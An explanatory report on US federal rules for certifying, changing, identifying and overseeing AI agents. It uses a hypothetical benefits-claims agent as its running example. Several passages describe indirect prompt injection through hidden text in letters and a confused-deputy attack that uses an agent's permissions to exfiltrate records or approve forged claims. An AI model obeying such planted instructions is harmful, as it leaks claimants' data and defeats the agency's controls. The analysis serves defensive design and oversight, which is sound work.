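By the fall of 2026, AI companies were prominent among the early users of 20x. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that Perplexity, the AI search company, was the first company to earn a Class C certification under the full Consolidated Rules. ChatGPT and more than a dozen other products already had Class C certifications from the 20x pilot phase, and Google's Gemini for Government had a 20x certification at Class B. Nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process. No product yet had a 20x certification at Class D.

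Perplexity's certification covers its Enterprise product and its API Platform, which lets customers' software call Perplexity's models. Will reports that the certification allows GSA and the Agriculture Department to use these products. Under FedRAMP's rules, each agency must still issue an ATO for its own system.

Assessors for a 20x certification examine the vendor's security using Key Security Indicators, which are the outcomes FedRAMP requires a vendor to demonstrate. The assessment is more rigorous at Class C than at lower classes. An agency can therefore conclude that Perplexity has shown it protects its service and its customers' data to that standard.

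The certification does not establish that the sources cited in an answer support the answer. It also does not cover any agent an agency might build on the API. If the Agriculture Department connected such an agent to its grants system, the vendor's assessors would not have seen the grants system, the agent's instructions or the account it uses.

The company presents live web search as a benefit of the certified product, but any page on the open web could contain hidden instructions, as in indirect prompt injection. Only the customer can assess this risk, because it depends on how they use the product. The risk is small if an employee reads the answer and checks the links, but greater if an agent reads the page and then sends an email.

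### Whether a certified agent is safe to let act

Anyone can check that FedRAMP has certified the service the benefits agency uses. It is also roughly right to call the service secure, if "secure" means that the vendor has shown it can protect the service against intruders, and if the agency configures it properly. A manager might reason from this that the agency can safely let the AI agent close claims.

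An agent that outsiders cannot tamper with may still act in ways the agency would not want. The manager's conclusion tacitly assumes otherwise. Suppose two claimants share a name and birth date, and the agent files one man's death certificate under the other's claim and closes that claim. Every statement in the certification package would still be true, because no intruder was involved, the vendor's encryption worked and the agent used only the permissions the agency had given it.

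FedRAMP's definitions have much the same gap as the FIPS 199 definition of integrity. Under them, a vulnerability is a weakness that could help an *unauthorized* effort to harm the system, and an incident requires a lack of lawful authority or a breach of law or policy. So the vendor might have nothing to put in its next quarterly report, even if the agent had confused claimants a hundred times.

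Defenders of certification can reasonably argue that it limits the damage when someone takes control of an agent, even though it doesn't assess the agent's judgment. Vendors must supply a secure configuration guide, and agencies must review it and set the relevant options. If the guide explains how to disable outgoing email or restrict administrative accounts to named employees, an agency that follows it leaves a hijacked agent with fewer ways to do harm.

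FedRAMP's vulnerability rules also help with agents. They classify a vulnerability as internet-reachable if text or data from the public internet can trigger it, even when the affected component has no direct connection to the internet. An agent's weakness to instructions hidden in a claimant's attachment fits that description. Once a vendor knows that a particular trick defeats its protections, it should track and fix the flaw as a vulnerability, and it has to meet FedRAMP's time frames or report that it did not.

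This reply works for a compromised agent, within limits. The guide can only describe settings that the vendor has built, and those settings help only if the agency uses them. A vendor can also avoid the deadlines by listing a weakness it does not intend to fix fully as an "accepted vulnerability". Developers have no complete defense against hidden instructions, so vendors may well list susceptibility to them this way. The agency would then at least know about the weakness and could narrow the agent's permissions. For the agent that confuses two claimants, however, the reply adds nothing to the agency's own limits on permissions.

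### FedRAMP's test for changes

Both the certification and the ATO describe a service at a particular time, but vendors change AI products often. Three tests determine whether a change leads to a notice or a new review. Each uses different criteria and is applied by different people.

Until early 2026, a vendor with a FedRAMP authorization had to ask the government's permission before making a significant change. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls this requirement one of the largest historical reasons vendors built separate government versions of their products. In February 2026, FedRAMP began generally letting vendors notify agencies instead, and the Consolidated Rules make those notices mandatory.

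The test begins with NIST's definition of a significant change, one that is likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy posture. The vendor itself decides whether a change meets the definition and then sorts it into one of four kinds, under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026):

- *Routine recurring changes*, such as normal patches and code improvements, need no notice.
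- *Adaptive changes* do not recur routinely but bring no substantial new security risk. The vendor must notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing one.
- *Transformative changes* bring risks that assessors must examine in depth. The vendor must give notice of its initial plans at least 30 business days before it starts and of its final plans at least 10 business days before. It sends further notices after finishing the change and after verifying it.
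- *Class changes*, which would move the whole service to a different certification class, require a new assessment.

Two of the program's examples concern AI. Adding a model to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it does not expose agencies' data to a new service. Adding an AI capability that affects that data differently is transformative, for instance when the vendor uses another company's service or trains on the data.

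Vendors must keep records of how they classified each change and show them to FedRAMP on request. In an emergency, they can make a change first and send the notices afterwards. In October 2026, FedRAMP linked the classification step to the SP 800-53 control on analyzing the impact of changes, but left the tests as they were. None of these rules applies to Class A services, so an agency piloting an agent on a Class A service should ask for notice of changes in its contract.

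FedRAMP requires agencies to let certified services follow its rules, so an agency that insisted on approving each new model, when the rules require only notice, would probably breach that requirement. FedRAMP can require advance approval, but only as part of a corrective action plan or another agreement with the vendor. An agency that dislikes a change can raise its concerns, tighten its own settings or stop using the service.

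### The tests in M-25-21 and the GSA clause

OMB's memorandum on using AI, M-25-21, has a test based on the effect on people. Under it, a "significant modification" is an update to an AI application, or to the setting in which an agency uses it, that meaningfully alters its impact. One sign is that earlier evaluations or documentation have become misleading. A change can meet this test without affecting security. If the benefits agency moved its agent from housing claims to disability claims, the software and its defenses would be the same, but the old test results would be of little use in judging the new work. The agency decides whether a change is significant, and that decision matters most for high-impact AI, for which the memorandum requires testing and an impact assessment.

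The third test is in the contract clause that GSA adopted in the fall of 2026. The clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that this includes agentic systems. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about changes that materially increase bias in the output, weaken guardrails or behavioral constraints, or make the output less truthful or the system perform worse.

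*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the notice is not an advance warning, because the seven days run from when the contractor identifies such a change. A contractor that does little testing may identify a problem late or never. The notice must explain the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and what negative effects the contractor found. That is more useful to someone worried about an agent's behavior than a FedRAMP notice, which concentrates on security.

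The clause has separate rules for replacing a model. Before retiring one, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old model and its successor, with an overlap of at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company retires the model, a reseller must tell the agency within five business days of learning about it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

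### Four changes to the benefits agent

The table applies the three tests to four changes. It assumes that the vendor makes the first three changes, its service is certified at Class B or above, and the contract contains the GSA clause. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before any claim. Accumulated memory means notes that the agent saves from one claim and uses on later ones.

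| Change | FedRAMP | M-25-21 | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced model | Usually adaptive, with notice afterwards | Probably a significant modification if the agent decides or closes claims | Notice if the vendor finds the new model materially worse; efforts to give early access |
| New tool | Transformative if it sends data to another company; otherwise often adaptive | Likely, if the agent can now do something new to claimants | No notice unless the tool weakens constraints or results |
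| Rewritten system prompt | Often routine, with no notice | Depends on whether it changes how the agent treats claims | Notice if it materially weakens constraints or results |
| Accumulated memory | Probably no reportable change | Possible if its effects are large, but easy to miss | Unlikely, unless the vendor detects a decline |

FedRAMP's example is about adding a model, but replacing one with another that runs on the same service and sees the same data looks similar. If FedRAMP treats it the same way, the agency could learn of the switch up to 10 business days afterward. At the hypothetical limit of forty closures a day, the agent could have closed 400 claims by then. The successor-access term in the GSA clause is better protection because it gives the agency a chance to run the old and new models on the same test claims. But the term requires only reasonable efforts, and the agency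 must have test claims ready.

**New tool.** Suppose the vendor adds an identity check run by another company, and the agent starts sending that company claimants' names and birth dates. FedRAMP's rules work well here because they give the agency about six weeks to object or block the connection. The GSA clause may not apply, because it covers systems that get worse, and an agent with a new tool may perform better on every measure the vendor tracks. If the agency connects a tool of its own, the vendor has nothing to report under either set of rules. The agency's official then has to consider the new connection under the ATO, and the agency has to consider the connection's effect on claimants under M-25-21.

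**Rewritten system prompt.** A vendor may edit the system prompt every week, and FedRAMP's description of routine changes includes normal improvements from a regular development cycle. But deleting a line that tells the agent to ignore instructions in attachments weakens the system's security, so the vendor should not treat that edit as routine. Deleting a line that tells the agent to consult an employee before closing a claim has a less obvious effect on security, but it weakens a behavioral constraint, and the GSA clause should require notice. Agencies usually write their own instructions too, and neither FedRAMP nor the clause provides any check on those.

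**Accumulated memory** is the hardest case because nobody decides to make the change. After employees correct it several times, the agent might note that payslips from a certain employer are often forged. Months later it might be closing honest claims from that employer's staff. FedRAMP uses "drift" for changes that take a system away from the state assessors examined, but its common examples are configurations, software, privileges, running processes and availability. Saved notes are closer to data than to any of these. M-25-21 could still apply, since the agency's earlier tests no longer reflect how the agent handles claims, but someone would first have to notice the change.

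When nothing else triggers a review, the agency can set conditions for continued use in its own ATO. It could have the agent's memory cleared every month, or require the agent to process the same hundred test claims each week and have an employee investigate whenever the answers change. The weekly test would also detect a replaced model or an edited prompt that the vendor had considered too minor to report.

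## Whose identity and permissions an agent uses

Before the benefits agency's case system releases a claim to the agent, it checks the account the agent is using. Authentication verifies that the user is entitled to use the account, through a password, a cryptographic key or other proof. Authorization determines what the account may do, such as read a claim but not close it. (The word has a narrower meaning here than in "authorization to operate".) The agency must decide whether the agent will use a caseworker's account, an account shared with other software, or an account of its own.

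Two principles limit what an account should be able to do. Under least privilege, an account has only the access its task requires. Under separation of duties, nobody can complete a sensitive task alone, so the clerk who adds a new payee cannot also approve the payment. Auditors relied on separation of duties long before computers, because it means a person needs an accomplice to commit fraud.

### Identity rules for people and for software

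Federal identity rules were first written for people. Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12, issued in 2004, requires a common standard of identification for federal employees and contractors. Under that standard, each person carries a personal identity verification (PIV) card containing cryptographic keys, which the holder unlocks with a PIN. An agency issues the card only after checking the person's identity and background. Software cannot go through those checks, so an agent that logs in with a PIV card is using one issued to an employee or contractor.

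OMB's identity policy also covers software. In Memorandum M-19-17, OMB (2019) defines an identity as the unique representation of a subject, which may be a person, a device, a "non-person entity" or an automated technology. A non-person identity is a credentialed account that belongs to software or a device. The memorandum, which mentions both robotic process automation and AI, requires agencies to keep such identities distinguishable and auditable, and to be able to revoke their credentials.

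In January 2022, following an executive order on cybersecurity, OMB issued its zero-trust memorandum, M-22-09. Under zero trust, a system checks who is making a request and whether they should have access, even when the request comes from inside the agency's network. OMB gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet specific goals, including login methods that resist phishing. The identity goals mostly concern staff and the devices they use, so they help less with software that logs in with a key.

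One control in NIST's more detailed control catalog, SP 800-53, requires a system to identify each user uniquely and to link that identity to any process acting for the user. For systems rated moderate or high, other controls require separation of duties and least privilege, and least privilege also covers processes acting for users. The catalog also has a control for authenticating software services, but NIST left it out of the standard baselines, so it applies only where an agency adds it.

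The idea of a process acting for a user fits a word processor, which opens the files its user picks. It fits less well for an agent that works through a queue overnight and picks the files itself.

### Three designs for the benefits agent

Suppose a caseworker named Ortiz logs in each morning and leaves an agent working under her login. The agent can reach everything she can, including her mailbox and perhaps her own payroll record. The log lists Ortiz as having closed every claim, whether she or the agent did it, so if a claimant appeals, neither she nor the agency can prove which decisions were hers. To stop the agent, an administrator must end her session or lock her account, which stops her work too.

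NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, says this kind of credential sharing is already common. It warns that an agent with a user's local account can impersonate that user and act without the user's full understanding. Sharing credentials is also hard to reconcile with M-19-17, because nobody could tell the agent from Ortiz.

An agency could add the agent to a service account that its mailroom scanner and nightly reports already share. This would be quick, but the account would then need every permission that any of the three programs needs. The log would show the account's name but not which program acted. If engineers changed the account's key to shut out the agent, the scanner and the reports would also stop until they received the new key.

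Such accounts often rely on a fixed key that works for anyone who has it. NIST notes that developers leave these keys in configuration files and logs, where others can find them. A thief could then close claims from another computer, and the log would look the same as if the agent had closed them.

When an agent has its own identity, the agency registers it, gives it a cryptographic key and names an office responsible for it. When the queue assigns a claim, an authorization server issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that specifies which agent may act, for whom, on which claim, in what ways and until when. The rights passed to the agent for this purpose are called delegated permissions. The agent presents the token with each request, and the case system checks it before responding.

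The log can then show that the agent closed the claim under authority from a particular office or employee. According to Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions asked in comments to NIST for logs that clearly distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. For the benefits agent, that means recording both the assignment and the closure.

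An administrator can withdraw the agent's access by disabling its registration, without interrupting Ortiz or the scanner. However, a token already issued may work until it expires unless the case system checks for cancellations. The delay is tolerable if the token lasts ten minutes, but a token that lasts all day could give the agent time to finish its forty closures.

| Design | What the agent can reach | Name in the log | How the agency withdraws access |
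|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Everything the caseworker can | The caseworker | End the caseworker's session or lock the account |
| Shared service account | Everything any program on the account needs | The shared account | Change the key for every program |
| Own identity, delegated rights | The assigned claim, for a limited time | The agent and whoever delegated the task | Disable the agent and cancel its tokens |

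Much of the technology for giving an agent its own identity exists. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, a standard for issuing tokens with limited rights, and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running software a cryptographic identity. Engineers can also tie a token to a key that only the agent holds, so that a stolen token is useless by itself. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes their recommendations to agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

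The benefits agency's older software may be the harder problem. If its case system recognizes only broad roles such as "claims examiner", it cannot enforce a token that limits the agent to one claim. The log would identify the agent by name, but the agent could still open every file. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST of a similar mismatch, in which agents need fine-grained results from identity infrastructure that is still maturing.

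Sub-agents complicate delegation because each one should receive fewer rights than the main agent, and those rights should expire when its task is done. NIST describes emerging specifications for passing such limits along a chain of agents. Without these specifications, an engineer under time pressure may give every sub-agent the main agent's token.

### A letter with hidden instructions

A letter supporting a claim could contain instructions, in text a human reader would not notice, to look up another person's earnings record and include it in the reply. An agent that followed them would be using valid permissions to carry out an indirect prompt injection attack.

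The agent passes every access check. It presents its own key, and it is allowed to read earnings records, which every claim requires, and to write to claimants. The log shows a lookup and an email, as it does for hundreds of honest claims. Access control checks whether a rule allows an account to take an action on a resource. It does not evaluate the reason for the action, which is the only thing wrong in this case.

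In what security specialists call a "confused deputy" attack, someone who lacks a permission gets a trusted program to use its own. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government cybersecurity agencies, gives a procurement example. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to an agent and uses the agent's excessive permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

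Narrower permissions would still prevent much of the harm. If the agent's token covers only the claim it is processing, looking up another person's record fails even if the agent follows the hidden text. The refusal also leaves a suspicious trace, since an agent working on one claim has no ordinary reason to request a stranger's earnings. Restricting email to the address on file would stop the agent from following an instruction to send the claimant's own papers elsewhere.

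The agency could also divide the work. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At the benefits agency, a reader could open letters but have no access to mail or databases. It would pass a few fixed fields, such as the employer's name and the monthly wage, to another component that could edit the case file but never received the letter. Hidden text in a letter could still make the reader report a false wage, but it could not easily make the other component look up a stranger.

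None of this helps if the hidden text tells the agent to accept a forged payslip and approve the sender's own claim, because the agent is then using the right tools on the right claim. The agency needs separation of duties, with someone else confirming the evidence before the agency pays. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second employee, because it may follow the same instructions if it reads the same letter. This weakens the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendation that multiple agents approve moderate-risk actions. For high-stakes actions, the guidance adds human approval.

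NIST warns that requiring human approval can lead to consent fatigue, in which people who receive constant requests begin to click "allow" without reading. If Ortiz had to approve every lookup, she would probably stop reading the requests within a week. It would be better to ask her only about steps that are costly or hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which steps those are.

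To detect the injection itself, the agency would need something other than access control, such as filters on incoming text or software that looks for unusual behavior. The same guidance recommends both, but describes input controls as only a partial remedy.

### The 2026 guidance and its legal force

So far, NIST has raised more questions about agents' identities than it has answered. In a February draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They also asked how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, how to link that action to a human's approval, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

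The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk scheduled for November. Galluzzo still called the resulting demonstration project "planned". Booth and colleagues expected the project to end in a practice guide, with example systems that NIST would build from commercial products. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), posted in October, continued the series of posts that began in August.

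NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) adds research on how to authenticate agents, but any guidelines it produces will also be voluntary.

CISA (2026), the US agency that helps defend civilian government networks, announced more specific joint guidance on May 1 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, that organizations deny access to any agent missing from a trusted registry, and that agents receive credentials for powerful actions only when they need them. They also recommend checking permissions at every request, because an agent whose permissions are checked only at startup may keep access it should have lost.

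The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, saying organizations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The benefits agent reads diagnoses and can end a person's claim, so it would fall outside that limit even with perfect credentials. Two US agencies have endorsed this advice, and a third would have to disregard it to run the agent as designed.

The third agency may do so, because the guidance is advisory. CISA can issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow, but it did not issue this document as one. The mandatory rules are older and more general. Directive 12 governs employees' cards, OMB's memoranda bind agencies until OMB replaces them, and FISMA requires agencies to apply the SP 800-53 controls they select for a system. These rules cover the agent because they apply to the agency's systems and accounts regardless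 of what uses them.

An authorizing official can make the advice binding in a particular case. If the authorization to operate (ATO) requires the agent to have a separate identity and tokens that expire within ten minutes, the agency must comply or go back to the official.

### Whether agents need a new category

People who would treat an agent as one more non-person identity can cite M-19-17, which already covers automated technology. NIST describes shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access as problems that identity specialists have fought for decades, and argues that future protocols for agents should build on existing standards. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly calls AI systems fundamentally IT systems and wants organizations to secure them within established frameworks. An agency that waited for a new category might also leave its agent using Ortiz's login in the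 meantime.

The first argument for a new approach is that an agent's actions are hard to predict. An ordinary service account runs a program whose actions engineers can list, so they can grant only the rights it needs. An agent may need different rights for each claim. In a comment on NIST's post, one reader argued that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another pointed out that an agent can change tools or hand work to another agent until the work no longer matches what anyone approved, even though every permission is valid. The multinational guidance also acknowledges that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

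Boese, Peretti and colleagues (2026), a working group that includes federal staff writing in a personal capacity, consider it unclear in *Agentic AI White Paper* whether the programmer, the agency or the AI is responsible for a harmful decision. This somewhat overstates the problem in a federal agency, where a named authorizing official has accepted the system's risk. But that acceptance does not settle who should have caught a single wrongly closed claim.

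Most of these objections are about authority and judgment, which identity rules never settled for people either. Ortiz's card proves who she is, and her permissions let her close claims, but neither shows that she closed the right ones. The agency relies on training, supervision and discipline for that. An agent needs substitutes for these, which a new type of account would not provide. For agents inside the agency, the existing category seems adequate if each account also records who delegated the work, for what purpose and for how long.

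Giving an agent its own identity and permissions works less well when the agency does not control the agent. A claimant might give a personal AI agent their password for a benefits agency's website and ask it to file a claim. The agency cannot register that agent or limit its rights separately from the claimant's, and its log will show only that the claimant signed in. NIST acknowledges that organizations may be unable to distinguish such an agent from its user, and that work on credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of their initial project.

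## High-impact AI: when an agent's output is the principal basis for a decision

The benefits agent's credentials and permissions determine which claims it can open or close, regardless of how a closure would affect the claimant. M-25-21, OMB's April 2025 memorandum on using AI, does take that effect into account. It requires agencies to apply seven safeguards, called minimum practices, to "high-impact" AI. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they had applied them. They must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices and small pilots are exempt.

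OMB does not appear to have amended or replaced the memorandum. In early July 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda still included it and showed no successor. In late August, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that M-25-21 prevails wherever the two documents conflict.

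### The parts of the definition

OMB defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions", provided that their effect is legal, material, binding or significant and falls on at least one of these interests:

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of an individual or entity
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
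- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, such as valuable property and sensitive or classified information

Under President Biden, OMB had separate labels for AI that affected rights and safety. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the single "high-impact" category that replaced them as a way to track uses that need "heightened due diligence". The threshold changed less than the labels, since both administrations' definitions depend on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision, as FedScoop reported.

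A chatbot's output is text that somebody reads. An agent also outputs commands, such as an instruction to the mail system or a change to the case file. When the benefits agent closes a claim, its output triggers the closure rather than just informing it. It would be odd to read the definition as covering advice but not commands, and OMB counts AI that fully automates a decision among the sources of risk.

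The definition covers a *decision or action*, so no formal ruling is needed. An agent that emails a diagnosis to the wrong address has taken an action that affects someone's privacy. The *kind of effect* can be any of the four that OMB names. Closing a claim has a legal effect. A three-month delay may have no legal effect, but it is material to a claimant who owes rent. The effect must also be on a *protected interest*, which excludes an agent that books meeting rooms.

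OMB does not define *principal basis*, the term that causes most of the disagreement. It wrote "a" principal basis, so an output can qualify even if it is not the only one. OMB also says that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision, so an agency cannot take its agent out of the category just by adding an employee who clicks "approve".

### Uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact

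OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. The benefits category covers people's ability to apply for critical services and benefits, rulings on their requests, continued eligibility, access to the computer systems they use to claim, fraud detection and penalties. The invented agent fits several parts of this category. If it also translates claimants' letters, and the translations directly inform an agency decision, that use falls under a separate category.

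The federal employment category covers screening applicants, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal. It also includes reassigning workers to new tasks or teams, so an agent that moves caseworkers between queues might qualify. In law enforcement, the list covers forecasting crime, identifying suspects, assessing the risk that individuals pose, matching faces or fingerprints, monitoring social media, and decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. For critical infrastructure, it covers only safety-critical functions, such as operating the floodgates of a federal dam.

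The presumption is weaker than it looks because OMB applies it to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision in one of these categories. On a literal reading, a use must meet the most disputed part of the definition before the presumption applies. A footnote adds that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

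Kupor reads the presumption more strictly, as requiring agencies to treat a use in a listed category as high-impact unless they determine, on documented facts, that it does not meet the definition. Under M-25-21, an official who reaches that conclusion must explain it in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule it at any time.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classifies two of its AI pilots differently, though both select material for an employee to look at. Mondaq's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence* describes a pilot in which generative AI summarizes public comments and drafts replies. EPA does not class it as high-impact because, it says, the output is not the principal basis for decisions. The other pilot, BriefCam, picks out segments of surveillance video for EPA's special agents, and EPA presumes it to be high-impact. The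 most likely reason for the difference is that OMB's list includes law enforcement tools but not tools for answering public comments.

Each agency makes these determinations for itself, and the Federation of American Scientists warns of fragmented governance that protects people unevenly.

### Justification and influence

Kupor gives the fullest official reading of "principal basis", calling the test "functional, not formal". An agency should identify what in fact justifies the decision. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the output generally isn't a principal basis, because the official's review justifies the decision. If officials in practice ratify whatever the AI produces, the output is a principal basis even if an official signs the decision. A written rationale that only restates the AI's is a sign of this.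 Kupor consulted OMB but was writing about hiring, and the memo's assessments are not OMB determinations. However, the same phrase governs benefits decisions.

OPM published this guidance because it thought agencies were too cautious. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr gives the example of checking whether an applicant meets a job's minimum qualifications. The job requirements and the résumé determine the outcome, so AI that highlights the relevant lines supports the decision without becoming its basis, as long as the official considers the whole application package.

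Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries said that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without being covered by the safeguards. An AI that assesses candidates and recommends some of them affects who gets the job, even if an official makes the choice.

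OPM is describing what justifies a decision, while Anex-Ries is describing what influences it, and the two can differ. For example, a caseworker might read an agent's summary of a claim that points to a gap in the claimant's employment, confirm the gap in the file and refuse the claim. Page 14 of the file explains the gap, but the agent did not mention that page, and she stopped reading once she had confirmed the gap.

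This decision should fail Kupor's test, which requires the official to consider the entire package and to be able to reach the same result from the source documents. But the record would show that the official checked the file and cited a page from it, so an auditor would probably conclude that the AI had only helped.

The agency could test the agent's influence by giving caseworkers a random sample of claims without the agent's summary and comparing their refusal rate with the rate for claims that include it. If caseworkers refused a noticeably smaller share of the claims without summaries, the agent would be influencing decisions more than the files suggest. Kupor's memo does not require such a comparison, although it does make sampling and quality assurance a condition of relying on AI to screen applicants.

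The word "basis" supports OPM's reading, since it ordinarily means a ground for a decision, not everything that affected it. But OMB also recognizes risk where AI "merely informs" a decision, or where the people involved do not know how much it influenced them. An agency concerned about those risks can apply the seven practices to a use that falls just short of the definition.

### Four uses of the benefits agent

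When an agent puts the claims most likely to be valid at the top of the queue and a caseworker then reads each file in full, the caseworker's reading is the basis for the award or refusal, but the agent's ranking determines how long each claimant waits. Nobody independently decided that the claimant in place 9,000 should be paid three months after the claimant in place 10. The order hardly matters if the agency clears the queue every day. But if caseworkers never reach the bottom, the ranking has the same effect as refusing the claims there, and the agency should treat it as high-impact.

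When an agent produces a score, a reviewer also needs to be able to trace how it got there. Kupor would let a human certify an AI's scores for job candidates only if each score can be traced to the adopted criteria and the candidate's own answers. If nobody can review how the AI reached a score, the score is likely a principal basis for the decision, even if an official signs off on the score. An example would be a claims agent that gives a file "82" without reasons.

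**Closing a claim after an unanswered email.** This use is high-impact because the closure ends the claimant's access to a benefit and the agent's output is its principal basis. The agent decided that a document was missing, worded the request and judged that no reply had come. It could have been wrong at any of these steps, and no employee reviewed them. The agency might argue that the basis is its own rule, which treats a claim as abandoned after 30 days of silence, and that counting the days doesn't require AI, but it still relied on the agent's judgments to apply that rule.

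The answer probably stays the same if the agent only sends the email and an ordinary script closes the claim on day 31, because the closure still depends on the agent's judgment that the agency needed another document. The answer would change if an employee checked the file and confirmed that the agency needed the document before the 30 days began.

An agent that silently skips a claim appears to produce no output, and the definition of high-impact AI requires one. OMB's guidance on understanding risk includes AI that performs a background task or "silently declines to take an action", but that passage explains how risks arise and does not extend the definition. The better argument is that the agent usually produces something, such as a list of claims ready for payment, and leaving a name off the list is part of that output. This argument fails if the agent crashes on a damaged attachment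 before producing anything, though the claimant is no better off.

Kupor deals with a similar problem in checks of hiring files, where an official must still make the required certification even if the AI gives no warning. The benefits agency could likewise refuse to treat a claim's absence from the agent's list as a finding about the claim. It could also run a plain script every night to find received claims that have no recorded outcome and send them to an employee.

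An agency might split a decision among five agents: one extracts wages from payslips, another matches identities, a third calculates household income, a fourth drafts the finding and a fifth enters it. The team behind each agent could say that the agent's output is only one of five inputs. If the agency accepted that argument from every team, none of the agents would count as a principal basis for the decision, even though no human made it.

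Two texts count against splitting the work up this way. For its inventory, OMB defines an AI use case as the specific scenario in which an agency uses AI to carry out its mission, and here that scenario is deciding claims, not reading payslips. Kupor also considers downstream effects, so an agency should treat AI drafting of the criteria for judging applicants as high-impact if nobody validates the criteria, even though they name no applicant. The agency should treat the first agent's extraction of the wage figure the same way if every later step depends on that figure and no employee checks it.

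### The seven practices applied to the agent

An agency that lets the agent close claims must therefore follow all seven practices. OMB tells agencies to keep the practices proportionate to the risk and does not specify most of the details.

Before deploying the agent, the agency must test it, prepare plans to reduce the risks and identify the expected benefits. The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes. Agencies often cannot inspect a vendor's model, in which case they must test it in other ways, such as querying the service and observing its outputs or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. The benefits agency could run the agent on old claims in a copy of its case system, with a dummy mailbox for outgoing email. Some simulated claimants should reply late, from a different address or to the wrong mailbox.

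The agency must also complete an *impact assessment* covering the agent's purpose, its benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and sends comments to the official who signs to accept the risk. The Labor Department documents its adherence to the high-impact practices on an Impact Assessment Form, according to FedScoop.

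That signature is separate from the one on the authorization to operate (ATO). OMB wants officials at the lowest appropriate level to accept the risk of an AI use, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the results of the work. At the benefits agency, that would probably be the head of claims processing. The authorizing official may know a lot about encryption but little about how a family is affected when its claim is lost for six weeks.

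*Monitoring* continues after deployment, through testing and periodic human review where feasible, and must be able to detect changes in the AI, the data and the setting. The agency might have employees reopen fifty randomly chosen closures each month and track how often they reverse the agent for each kind of claim and each group of claimants. A sudden rise in reversals among people who work for one employer would expose a bad note in the agent's accumulated memory.

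*Training* must be specific to the system and prepare operators to interpret the AI's output and act on it. An agent that works alone overnight has no operator in the usual sense, but some employees configure it, some receive the claims it refers, and someone must be able to stop it. The caseworkers could practice on files with planted errors, including a fluent summary that leaves out a page.

Under the practice on *human oversight*, the agency must provide oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm. OMB does not require a human to approve every decision, which helps agencies with too few staff, such as the Agriculture Department in Will's report. OMB's example of when prior approval is impracticable is a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, but closing a claim is never that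 urgent. A sensible fail-safe would leave a claim open whenever the agent is uncertain or a system it depends on is down, and would halt all closures if their number jumped.

The agency must, when appropriate, give people affected by the agent access to a timely *human review and a chance to appeal*. It may extend an appeals process it already has, but it should check that the process covers closures for abandonment, since an appeals office set up for refusals may tell the claimant there is no decision to appeal. None of the seven practices expressly requires the agency to notify claimants that an AI closed their claim, and without a letter many would not know they had anything to contest.

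The last practice is to give end users and the public a way to submit *feedback*, where appropriate, and to use that feedback. OMB suggests usability tests, public hearings, requests for comment and surveys after a transaction. A survey sent with each payment would miss everyone whose claim the agent had wrongly closed. The agency would learn more by watching claimants try to answer the agent's emails on a phone, and by asking the charities that help people apply. Caseworkers are also end users, and may be the first to notice patterns in the agent's behavior.

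### Twenty steps at 98%

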